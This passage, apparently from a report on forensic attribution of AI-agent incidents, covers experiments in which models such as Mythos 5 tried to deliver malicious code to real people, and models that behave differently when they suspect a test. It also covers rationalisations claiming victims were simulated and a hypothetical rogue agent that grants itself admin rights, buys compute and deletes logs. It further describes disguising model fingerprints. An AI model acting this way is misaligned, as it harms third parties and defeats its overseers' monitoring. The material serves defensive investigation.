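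A second experiment comes closer to that. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
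|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Suppose one of these eight models made such an attempt in an exercise like these, and nobody knew which. If each was equally likely to have been running, the probability that it was Mythos 5 would be its rate of 60% divided by the sum of all eight rates, or about 55%. The probability that it was GPT-6 Astra would be about 30%. So although Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate, it would be only slightly more likely than not to be responsible. If the rates were right, the models at the bottom of the table would be very unlikely culprits.

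### Models that suspect a test

GPT-6 Astra's rate in particular may be unreliable, because a model that thinks nothing is real might do things it otherwise wouldn't. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the resumed attack, but kept it in the 100-exercise comparison with a warning. If Astra's true rate were 3% instead of 32%, the probability that Mythos 5 was responsible would rise from 55% to about 76%.

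Other models suspect that they are being tested, which can make them look better behaved than they are. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. An investigator who cleared Opus 5.5 on its perfect record would be assuming that the record reflects better behaviour.

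Throwing out every run in which a model mentions a simulation would remove some of the behaviour the investigator is looking for, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they aren't. In the real incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". It would also leave in any runs in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

The exercises may elicit misbehavior more often than ordinary work does, so the rates can be wrong even if no model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in the institute's original tests, but went as far as delivering malicious code in 60% of simulated runs. The likelihood ratios would still be correct if the simulation had inflated every model's rate by the same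 factor, but there is no particular reason to expect that it did.

### Running the right agent

Reruns have to reproduce the whole agent, including its model, prompt, tools and memory. A few lines telling Mythos 5 not to attack reduced the share of runs in which it attacked from 100% to 12%. An investigator who left a similar line out of a suspect's instructions could overestimate its likelihood of attacking by a factor of eight.

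The harness also affects the results. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the 100 exercises without replacing old history with summaries, and Opus 4.8, which reasons at great length, ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. They think its 8% might have been higher otherwise. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might well attack in an environment with fewer obstacles, so its 0% is weaker evidence of innocence than the same result from Opus 5.5 would be if test awareness were not an issue.

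A simulation contains only the opportunities that the investigator builds into it. If agent B really got onto the build server with a password from a forgotten file, and the rebuilt system doesn't contain that file, B won't create the administrator account in any run.

Sometimes the right model isn't available, because developers replace and withdraw models and may not give outsiders access to unreleased ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face intrusion, was done without access to the main model. Testing a closely related model instead can be misleading. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300, while Mythos 5 did so in three runs out of five, so rerunning only the newer version would have made the older one look very unlikely to be responsible. If no copy of the right model exists,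 the investigator may have to rely on the traces it left, such as its writing style or its choice of commands.

### How many runs are enough

A behaviour that never appears in a set of runs may still be possible. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Rates up to about 3/n therefore remain plausible after zero cases in n runs, a result known as the *rule of three*. Opus 5.5 had no cases in 300 runs, so rates up to about 1% remain plausible. GPT-5.5 had none in 500, so the limit is about 0.6%. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real situation. Both models had several runs on each of the same 100 exercises, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

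Measuring rare behaviour soon takes an impractical number of reruns. To show by reruns alone that B would create the administrator account less than one time in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 rogue runs in which B never created it. If an agent goes rogue in one run in twenty, that means 60,000 runs in total. Even the 0.02 for A's payment is hard to measure. Fifty rogue runs of A would contain one payment on average, but more than a third of the time they would contain none. Entering zero for A would then break Cromwell's rule. It is better to try 3/n and smaller figures, and see whether the conclusion about who did it changes.

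Breaking the incident into stages can help. Instead of waiting for a complete payment, the company could count how often A looks for a way to pay, then start a separate set of runs from that point and count how often A makes the payment. Multiplying the two frequencies gives an estimate of how often A would do both. The estimate will be wrong if the second set starts from situations that A would seldom have reached by itself, which was also the problem with resuming Mythos 5's attack halfway through.

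### Asking the model

Asking each candidate whether it would have done such a thing would take much less work, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that models' answers often disagreed with their behaviour. In the resumed attack, six of the seven models they compared frequently continued in situations where, when asked separately, they said that continuing would harm real people. The result depended on how the question was worded, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models.

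A model's explanations can be just as unreliable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise. It cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also became more likely to give that answer as the attack went on. But when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned in 25 of these runs, it judged that in 18 of them the new information suggested that the maintainer was real.

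The same caution applies to the reasoning a model writes while it works. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on this reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it, but they had no independent way to verify it.

When an investigator questions a suspect agent afterwards, the answers come from a new copy that has no record of the incident, unless the instance that acted is still running or its memory survives. The copy's "I would not have done that" is a prediction, which the investigator can test by running the copy.

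## Recognising a model by the traces it leaves

An investigator can sometimes identify the model that left a trace without knowing the agent's goal. Models differ in habits that have little to do with their goals, such as which words they use most, how long they pause between actions and whether they check their work. Researchers call the pattern of these habits a model's *fingerprint*. A *classifier*, a program trained to sort examples into labelled groups, can learn to recognise it.

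To build a classifier, the investigator first runs each known model many times and labels every trace with the model's name. The investigator then turns each trace into a list of numbers called *features*, such as the average pause between clicks or the frequency of certain letter combinations. The classifier learns which values go with which model. Finally, the investigator tests it on labelled runs kept out of training, because a classifier can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones.

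### Fingerprints in text

Early work identified models from the text they wrote. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sent eight questions to an application and identified which of 42 model versions had written the answers. It was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Asking a model for its name was much less reliable. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, gave its name as GPT-4.

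Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to distinguish five chat models without asking them special questions. They used 10,000 texts from each model for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each text barely reduced accuracy, so much of the difference between the models must be in which words they use. Accuracy was lower among four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing.

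After an incident, an investigator usually can't question the agent that caused it, and may have little or no text that it wrote. The remaining evidence is mostly a record of its actions.

### Fingerprints in actions

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same browser harness. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon. A script in the web pages recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records. They trained a classifier on half of the tasks, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter.

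The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A model's score is high only if the classifier finds most of that model's traces and seldom attributes other models' traces to it. The average over the 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, while guessing would score about 0.07. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. Timing helped the classifier most. A model's accuracy on the questions had no clear relation to how recognisable it was, so the classifier wasn't simply separating capable models from weak ones.

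The average recognition score rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete traces. This is a problem for incidents like E1, the company's new administrator account, which an agent could create with a few commands. Commands may be more distinctive than clicks, though. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes related work in which a classifier used the commands that attacking agents typed on a decoy computer to name the right model family in 98% of sessions. That test covered only seven models, each from a different family, and a single scenario.

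Identifying the model also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. On one set of tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues' score fell from 0.97 with two models to 0.78 with all 14. A company with three suspects that run different models therefore has an easier problem than the headline figures suggest.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined actions with network traces. They sent six web agents through the same seven pages, 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and with 30 sessions from each of three conventional web crawlers. Their classifier used four kinds of evidence:

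| Evidence | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests to the website | 86% | 10% |
| Settings of the encrypted connection | 77% | 10% |
| Headers, the technical details sent with each request | 82% | 10% |
| Mouse, keyboard and other behaviour on the page | 100% | 14% |

The crawlers did not interact with the page, so the last row covers only the six agents and the people. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical connection settings and headers, but they could be distinguished by their mouse movements and key presses. With all the evidence combined, the F1 score passed 0.6 after only three requests. At that stage most of the information came from the network, because the agents had done little on the page.

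Each agent had only 30 runs, so by the rule of three, a perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10% for any one agent. Kang and colleagues had also designed the pages to bring out differences between agents. Three of their six agents ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier distinguished those three by their harnesses. Some features may come from the machine rather than the agent. The order in which an agent offered encryption methods, for example, probably depended on its hardware and could change if someone moved the agent to another machine.

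### Attacks on decoy systems

*Say Shibboleth* comes closest to an investigation, because the researchers could observe only what reached the system under attack. They built decoys and had 15 models attack them. Each model ran in up to three general-purpose harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. The attacks covered seven kinds of task, and in the main tests each pairing of model and harness had six runs. To get the target passwords and keys, an agent had to state which model it was and write texts such as an entry in an operator's log. The table shows how often the researchers named the right model on the two decoys that collected both the agent's stated identity and its texts. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

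| Evidence | Familiar conditions | New kind of task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 88–90% | 88–90% | 88–90% |
| Writing style | 45–54% | 36–54% | 41–51% |
| Name, or style if there was no usable name | 91–92% | 91–92% | 90–92% |

The names needed some filtering to be useful. About a third of runs included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model, and on one decoy 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs, and skipping placeholders and commonly borrowed names raised that to 89%.

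A separate decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing among four harnesses. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model reads them, so the agent later tries to log in with a mangled password. Harnesses also have different time limits for slow commands, which a server can detect from when the connection drops. The researchers worked out the rules for telling harnesses apart from the harnesses' source code, without training a classifier. An investigator could look for similar signs in ordinary server logs, although a real server is less likely than a decoy to have triggered them.

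### From a classifier's answer to a likelihood ratio

If a classifier that is right 80% of the time names agent C as the author of a message, the probability that C wrote it may be higher or lower than 80%. The classifier's accuracy is an average over test examples, which usually include equal numbers from every candidate, and some candidates are easier to confuse than others.

A *confusion matrix* contains the missing detail. It lists, for each true author, how often the classifier gave each answer. The company in the running example has no such classifier, but if it trained one and tested it on 100 messages from each agent, the results might be:

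| True author | Classifier names A | Classifier names B | Classifier names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coding) | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| B (purchasing) | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| C (research) | 25 | 5 | 70 |

Each row gives the likelihoods of the three possible answers under one candidate. If A wrote a message, for instance, the classifier names C with probability 0.15. Suppose the company gives it the text of E4, the request for more capacity, and it names C. The relevant likelihoods are then the three in the last column:

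- C against A: 0.70 / 0.15 = 4.7
- C against B: 0.70 / 0.06 = 11.7

If the classifier had named A, the ratio of A to C would have been only 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which answer the classifier gives, even though its accuracy is 80% in both cases.

The probability that C wrote the message still depends on the prior. If A and C were the only possible authors and equally likely beforehand, the probability would be 82%. If A had been four times as likely as C beforehand, it would be 54%.

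The wording would also add to the evidence from E4 in the company's table. A request for more capacity is three times as probable under C as under A, and wording that leads the classifier to name C is 4.7 times as probable. Together, the request and its wording would favour C over A by a factor of 14.

Most classifiers also give each candidate a score, which can look like a probability. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) warns that its method's scores are relative likelihoods, not calibrated probabilities of identity. An investigator can still use scores by checking how often each candidate's test messages received similar ones. If 40 of C's messages and 2 of A's scored above 0.9 for C, a score in that range would favour C over A by a factor of 20. But with only two such messages from A, the true ratio could easily be half as large or several times larger.

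A zero in the matrix needs the same caution as a behaviour that never appears in reruns. If the classifier were tested on 100 of B's messages and mistook none for C's, the true rate of that mistake could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

Several messages from one agent aren't independent either. If something in A's instructions makes it write like C, the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them. If five messages each favour C by a factor of 4.7, multiplying those factors gives more than 2,000, which greatly overstates the evidence. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues avoid this by averaging all the text from a run and classifying the run once.

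### Authors missing from the training data

The matrix has no row for O, the catch-all. If an outsider wrote the message, the classifier would still output A, B or C, because those are its only options. This is *closed-set* recognition. In *open-set* recognition, the classifier can also output "unknown".

Open-set recognition, which requires detecting when a trace comes from a model outside the training data, is harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and tested whether the classifier rated that model's traces as less familiar than those of known models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, scored as low as 0.38 when it was removed, which means the classifier tended to rate its traces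 as more familiar than those of known models. A classifier that accurately identifies the models it was trained on may therefore fail to detect that the responsible model isn't one of them.

Wang and colleagues did better with coding agents, which they could give tasks of their choosing. They used six short tasks that showed, for example, whether an agent tested its changes and how it reacted when a test failed. Among 24 models, their closed-set accuracy was 91–99% in three harnesses, against 4% for guessing. For the open-set test, they kept 16 models as known and tested on four unseen ones. Their method accepted and correctly named 71–76% of samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 12–15% of those from unknown ones. LLMmap, which they adapted for comparison, wrongly accepted 90–100%, although, unlike their method, it had not been given examples from other unknown models beforehand.

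These figures can make the catch-all's likelihood less of a guess. Suppose the method accepts a trace as the work of a known model, M. In one harness, it accepted 76% of samples when the answer was right, and it accepted 15% of samples from unknown models as the work of some known model. If the unknown model is a close relative of M, nearly all of that 15% might be attributed to M, and the likelihood ratio in favour of M would be about 5. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the 16 known models, less than 1% of samples from unknown models would be attributed to M, and the ratio would be about 80.

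If an unlisted model was initially ten times as likely as M, a ratio of 5 gives M a probability of 33%, and a ratio of 80 gives it 89%. Wang and colleagues' unknown models came from the same families as their known ones, so the lower ratio may be more accurate when the unlisted model is a newly released version of M.

### Changed harnesses, tasks and versions

A classifier can fail even when the right model is in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models in two browser harnesses. When they trained and tested a classifier on the same harness, its F1 score was about 0.8. When they trained on one harness and tested on the other, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

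Classifiers also scored lower when the task changed. One that scored 0.79 on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 on another set, and classifiers moved between Wikipedia and Amazon scored below 0.3.

Changing the harness had much less effect on identification by writing style. In *Say Shibboleth*, it lowered the score by at most four percentage points, probably because a harness determines which actions are available and how long they take, but leaves most of what the model writes unchanged. The company could therefore compare the text of E4 with messages from many settings, but to train a classifier for E1 it would need runs of A and C in their own harnesses, doing similar work on a server.

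Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to become less accurate as the agents change, but they didn't test it on later versions. Adding a new version to a classifier is easy once someone has the traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain theirs in about three seconds, but collecting the original traces had taken about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models they accessed online. Investigators can still use saved traces after a developer withdraws the model, when they can no longer rerun it.

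Developers and users also *fine-tune* existing models, which means training them further on new examples, and this can make the fingerprint less distinct. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a study of tracing models back to the ones they came from, LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 models and among the top three for 11. An investigator who knows that a suspect is fine-tuned should therefore collect traces from the suspect itself rather than from its parent.

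### Deliberate disguise

Disguising a model's answers can make its fingerprint much less useful. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) altered the answers of nine small models while keeping most of their meaning. LLMmap's accuracy in identifying the models fell from 90–100% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model.

An investigator who knows about the disguise can often recover much of the lost accuracy. When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the instructions of four browsing models to make them behave more alike, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier on traces produced under the new instructions raised the score to 0.96. But this requires examples of the same disguise, which an investigator may not have.

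Some models that hide their names can also still be recognised by their writing style. In *Say Shibboleth*, six models instructed to give a false name did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The method that combined the two also fell to 8%, because it relied on the name whenever the name looked valid. When name and style point to different models, it is safer to treat them as separate observations and estimate how likely each candidate would be to produce both.

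Imitation is more dangerous than concealment because it can cast suspicion on an innocent agent, as forged signatures have done in older cyberattacks. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool their method by imitating another. Until someone tests this, the likelihood ratio from a confusion matrix applies only to agents that aren't trying to imitate others.

### What a fingerprint can identify

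A fingerprint is better at identifying the model than the running deployment or the operator. It may also identify the harness, which narrows down the deployments. If the company's A and C ran different models, knowing the model could settle which of them wrote E4. If they ran the same model in the same harness, any difference between their traces would have to come from their instructions, memory or tasks, and the likelihood ratio might be close to 1.

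An agent that switches between models, as MJ Rathbun did, may not have a single fingerprint. Wang and colleagues assumed that each sample came from one model and left mixtures of models for later work.

A fingerprint can't identify the operator, because thousands of customers can rent the same model and download the same harness. If two of them give their agents similar work, the traces are equally probable under either, and even a perfect classifier would give a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. A model's habits are the same for every account, so they can't lead to a particular one through a vendor's logs, as marked content can. At most, a fingerprint can help find the operator by showing which vendor to ask.

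## Weighing the candidates that remain

The company can now combine its four incidents, assuming for the moment that a single agent caused them all. Nothing yet singles out any of the three agents, so A, B and C each get a prior of 0.3, and O, the catch-all, gets 0.1. For each candidate, the company multiplies the prior by the four likelihoods:

- A: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000036
- B: 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0000072
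- C: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00036
- O: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000006

The products add up to about 0.000404. Dividing each by that total gives posteriors of 89% for C, 9% for A, 2% for B and 0.2% for O.

Taking the incidents one at a time leads to the same result and makes the effect of each one easier to see:

| Latest incident counted | A (coding) | B (purchasing) | C (research) | O (something else) |
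|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| E1: new administrator account | 58% | 0.2% | 39% | 3% |
| E2: payment to cloud provider | 22% | 1.5% | 73% | 3% |
| E3: deleted log entries | 23% | 1.5% | 75% | 0.8% |
| E4: request for more capacity | 9% | 2% | 89% | 0.2% |

C comes out well ahead, although A explains the administrator account better and B explains the payment much better. A would rarely have made the payment, and B could hardly have created the account. Because the likelihoods are multiplied together, one very low value greatly reduces a candidate's product, and none of C's is below 0.1.

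People who see only part of the evidence can therefore reason correctly and still accuse the wrong agent. If the build server staff knew only about the new account, they would suspect A. If the finance team knew only about the payment, they would give B a probability of about 75%.

The 89% is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. The evidence favours C over A by 10 to 1, but the likelihoods of the payment depend on β, the guess about how strongly a rogue agent prefers efficient plans. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.55, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1, and if β were 1, it would be about 40 to 1. The priors matter just as much. If the company had been running ten times as many coding agents as research agents, and each agent was equally likely to go rogue, A and C would be equally probable.

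### Evidence that separates nothing

The deleted log entries don't change the odds between A, B and C. They do count against O, but only because the company gave O a likelihood of 0.05, which was partly a guess.

Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer it was attacking was a planted part of the exercise, citing a file for an AI coding assistant in the project. This was the most common of its bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues reject it because a human who programs with such an assistant would explain the file equally well, so the file does little to distinguish the two possibilities.

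That is true of human programmers who use an assistant, but not all of them do. Suppose a planted maintainer would always have such a file and half of real maintainers have one. The file would then be twice as probable if the maintainer was planted, which makes it weak evidence. A ratio of 2 barely offsets the prior, since nearly everyone who maintains a project on a public website is a real person. Mythos 5 had noticed that its favoured hypothesis predicted the file, but had not checked how well the other hypothesis predicted it.

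Mythos 5 also argued that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. But it had found the project by searching for that theme, so any project it found would have matched. Investigators can easily make the same mistake. If they suspect C and search its logs for the names of cloud providers, finding several tells them very little until they run the same search on A and B.

### When two incidents are one act

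Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the incidents are independent once we know who the author is. That is doubtful for the payment and the request for more capacity, which went to the same provider. The rule that always holds is to multiply by the probability of each incident given the author *and* the incidents already counted:

P(E2 and E4 | C) = P(E2 | C) × P(E4 | E2, C)

Suppose the company discovers that the provider's order form automatically requests more capacity whenever a customer pays. Then E4 was certain once E2 had happened, whoever paid, and the last factor is 1 for every candidate. The evidence now favours C over A by only 3.3 to 1, and C's posterior falls back to 75%. If the form also generated the text of the request, a classifier's output about which agent wrote it wouldn't help identify the agent either.

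The payment's likelihood is the right one for the company to keep, because the agent's only act was to pay. Keeping the request's likelihood instead would give 2 to 1.

Usually the connection is looser than this. Any agent that has rented some capacity and found it too small is quite likely to ask for more. If A would ask for more 50% of the time after paying, and C 60% of the time, E4 contributes a factor of only 1.2 and the total comes to 4 to 1. But dependence can also strengthen a case. If A would ask for more only 10% of the time after paying, the factor is 6 and the total is 20 to 1. The company could estimate these figures by starting reruns of each agent just after the payment.

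Mythos 5 also counted one fact several times in its case against the maintainer. Besides the file, it pointed to a profile that mentioned AI coding tools, and to code changes that the maintainer had proposed and accepted within about a minute. We would expect all three from one person working with an AI coding assistant. If each is twice as likely for a planted maintainer as for a genuine one, multiplying them raises the odds of a plant by a factor of 8. But once one of them shows that the maintainer uses an assistant, the other two add little, so the true factor is probably closer to 2.

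### What makes an explanation the best

People care a great deal about whether a candidate's guilt would make sense of what happened, but we have not yet included this in the calculation. If C was responsible, a research agent short of computing power gave itself administrator rights, rented some capacity, covered its tracks and went back for more, so one motive would connect all four incidents. Is that a further reason to suspect C?

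The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the *likeliest* explanation, the one most probably true, from the *loveliest*, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. He thought loveliness is a guide to likeliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people who use Bayes' rule should let explanatory considerations guide their priors and, where necessary, their likelihoods. The company might use the story about computing power to help decide that the probability of C asking for more capacity is 0.3. It should not then raise C's posterior again because the story is a good one, since that would count the story twice.

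The encyclopedia criticizes the proposal for leaving open how much higher the prior of a lovely explanation should be. Someone who chose priors without considering explanation may already have given such an explanation a higher prior.

Bas van Fraassen raised a more basic objection, that better explanations are more informative and a more informative theory can't be more likely to be true. According to the encyclopedia, this is obvious only when one theory is the other with something added. Stories about motives often fit that description. "C is rogue and wants computing power" can't be more probable than "C is rogue". In the earlier example, where a rogue C had an even chance of wanting computing power, adding the motive doubles the likelihood of the payment but halves the prior, so the product stays the same. The motive makes the account more satisfying but doesn't strengthen the case against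 C.

On one definition of the "best" explanation, the calculation already includes everything that matters. Schupbach (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Cleaned Up and Made Respectable*, defines the *power* of an explanation as how much less surprising it makes the evidence. He proves that, on his measure, the most powerful explanation is always the one with the highest likelihood. Choosing the most powerful explanation therefore means using Bayes' rule without the priors.

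Ignoring the priors reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Schupbach simulated a million cases for each number of hypotheses from two to ten, giving the hypotheses random priors and likelihoods and choosing the true one according to the priors. With three hypotheses and a catch-all, as in the company's case, the most powerful explanation was true 94% as often as the most probable one. When he tested two hypotheses with modest errors in the priors, the rule that ignores priors did better. He kept the priors of the competing hypotheses fairly close together, reasoning that people don't ignore large differences, so the result doesn't apply where one suspect is far more likely than another from the start. For the company, both methods choose C, because A, B and C have equal priors. But a ranking by power doesn't show whether C's probability is 89% or 50%.

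### A bonus for good explanations

A more radical proposal gives the best explanation extra probability on top of what Bayes' rule allows. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, write the rule like this:

new probability of H = (prior × likelihood + bonus) / (the sum of the same expression over all hypotheses)

Only the hypothesis that explains the evidence best gets a bonus. With a bonus of zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

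People seem to do something similar without being told to. In an experiment that Douven and Schupbach reanalysed, 26 participants watched a researcher draw ten balls from one of two urns, which held different mixtures of black and white. After each draw, they rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far and estimated the probability that the balls came from the first urn. The correct probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in their estimates, and adding their ratings of the explanations raised this to 90%. An investigator who finds C's story coherent will probably go above 89% in the same way, and the dispute is about whether that is a mistake.

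Suppose the company sets the bonus at a tenth of the total of the four products. Giving it to C raises C's share only from 89% to 90%. If somebody on the team prefers the story about A and gives A the bonus instead, A's share nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%.

The result also depends on how the company divides its evidence. Suppose it updates after every incident, rewards whichever candidate best explains that incident, and gives no bonus for ties. A gets a bonus for the administrator account and B gets one for the payment, but C gets none because it never does better than tie on a single incident. C finishes at 78% and B at 13%, up from 2%. A defender of the rule could reasonably answer that the bonus should go to the best explanation of everything known so far, in which case C finishes at 91%. Bayes' rule gives C 89% however the company divides the evidence.

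Van Fraassen argued that any such rule makes a person's beliefs *incoherent*, meaning that the person will accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. For example, an investigator might be waiting to see whether a backup of the log contains a login by C, and think the chances are even. The investigator now puts the probability of C's guilt at 80% if the login is there, but after seeing it would apply the bonus rule and raise that to 90%.

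1. Today the investigator sells, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if C is guilty. The two sides agree to cancel the sale if the backup contains no login.
2. The investigator also bets $4, at even odds, that the login is there.
3. If it is, the investigator buys back the same ticket tomorrow for $90.

If the login is there, the investigator loses $10 on the ticket and wins $4 on the side bet. If it isn't, the investigator loses the $4. The investigator loses money either way, whichever agent is guilty, and could have predicted this. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *dynamic Dutch book*.

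In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen calls himself "a probabilist, though not a Bayesian" and allows rational people some free choice in how they change their opinions. He objects to a fixed rule that gives some hypotheses bonus probability, but he does not claim that everyone must follow Bayes' rule.

Douven and Schupbach reply that the loss comes from combining the bonus rule with particular rules about which bets are fair, and that Douven has described a combination that avoids it. They also object that losing money is a failure of practical judgement, which is different from believing something irrational. They think the bonus may be worth the risk, because in simulations with a coin of unknown bias, the bonus rule usually gave a high probability to the true bias sooner than Bayes' rule did.

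Speed matters to an investigator because a rogue agent may still be running. But the simulation used a long series of similar coin tosses, while the company has four dissimilar incidents. In *The Art of Abduction*, a 2023 review of Douven's later book of that name, Davey finds it unsurprising that the bonus helps in the cases Douven chose, and notes that Douven says little about how to recognise such cases in advance. Without a way to recognise them, an investigator who adds a bonus may become confident in the wrong agent sooner. For attribution, it is safer to use explanatory judgement when estimating the likelihoods, where colleagues can challenge each number, and not to adjust the posterior afterwards.

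### Reporting the result

The company could follow forensic practice and report likelihood ratios separately from priors. Its analysts know how the agents behave, but other staff may know better how many instances were running and which ones had caused trouble before. The analysts could report that, relative to A, the incidents are 10 times as probable under C, a fifth as probable under B, and about a twentieth as probable under O. Anyone can then combine those ratios with their own priors.

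With more than two candidates, investigators should avoid reporting a single ratio for "C rather than somebody else". The probability of the incidents under "somebody else" is an average over A, B and O, weighted by their priors. With the company's priors, the ratio is 19. If the company moved B's prior to A, the ratio would fall to about 12, even though the evidence about C had not changed.

Many laboratories also translate ratios into words. On the example scale in the European guideline for forensic reports, a ratio between 2 and 10 is weak support, one between 10 and 100 is moderate support, and one between 1,000 and 10,000 is strong support. The company's ratio of 10 to 1 for C against A is therefore on the border between weak and moderate, and it is clearly weak if the payment and the request were one act. This may surprise a manager who has just heard "89%", but much of the difference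 comes from the priors, which were equal for C and A before anyone had looked at the incidents.

Separate reporting also guards against the prosecutor's fallacy, which here would mean mistaking the probability of the incidents if A were the culprit for the probability that A is the culprit. If A were the culprit, the probability of these four incidents would be 0.00012, or about one in 8,300. A's posterior is much higher, at 9%, because the incidents were improbable under every candidate. Even under C, their probability is only about one in 830.

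The fallacy is especially dangerous when many instances share a model. Suppose the culprit certainly used an odd phrase in a message, and an innocent instance would use it one time in 1,000. Investigators test one instance and find that it uses the phrase. If 5,001 instances could have sent the message and nothing else distinguishes them, the prior odds that this one is guilty are 1 to 5,000. Multiplying by the ratio of 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%, because about five innocent instances would also use the phrase. Investigators would commit the fallacy if they treated one in 1,000 as the chance that the match is a coincidence and concluded that the instance is 99.9% likely to be guilty.

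The opposite mistake is to dismiss the phrase because several innocent instances would also use it. The phrase has raised the probability that this instance caused the incidents from one in 5,001 to one in six, and a second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 99.5%.

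## One agent or several

The company has assumed so far that a single agent caused all four incidents. If two agents were rogue, each may have caused only some of them. For example, A could have created the administrator account and B could have made the payment.

### Linking incidents

Police have the same problem when several burglaries are unsolved and nobody knows how many burglars there are. Researchers who study *crime linkage* compare how probable two crimes are if one person committed both with how probable they are if two different people did. This comparison gives a likelihood ratio, which an investigator can calculate before settling on a suspect.

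Take the administrator account and the payment, and suppose that A, B and C are equally likely to have caused either. If one agent caused both, the probability is the average of three products:

(0.3 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 3 = 0.0088

If two different agents caused the account and payment incidents, there are six ways to assign them, and the average probability is 0.039. The two incidents are therefore 4.4 times as probable with different agents as with the same one, because A and B are each good at one and bad at the other. The payment and the request for more capacity are 1.4 times as probable with the same agent as with different ones. The deleted log entries are equally likely under every agent, so the table gives no evidence linking them to any other incident.

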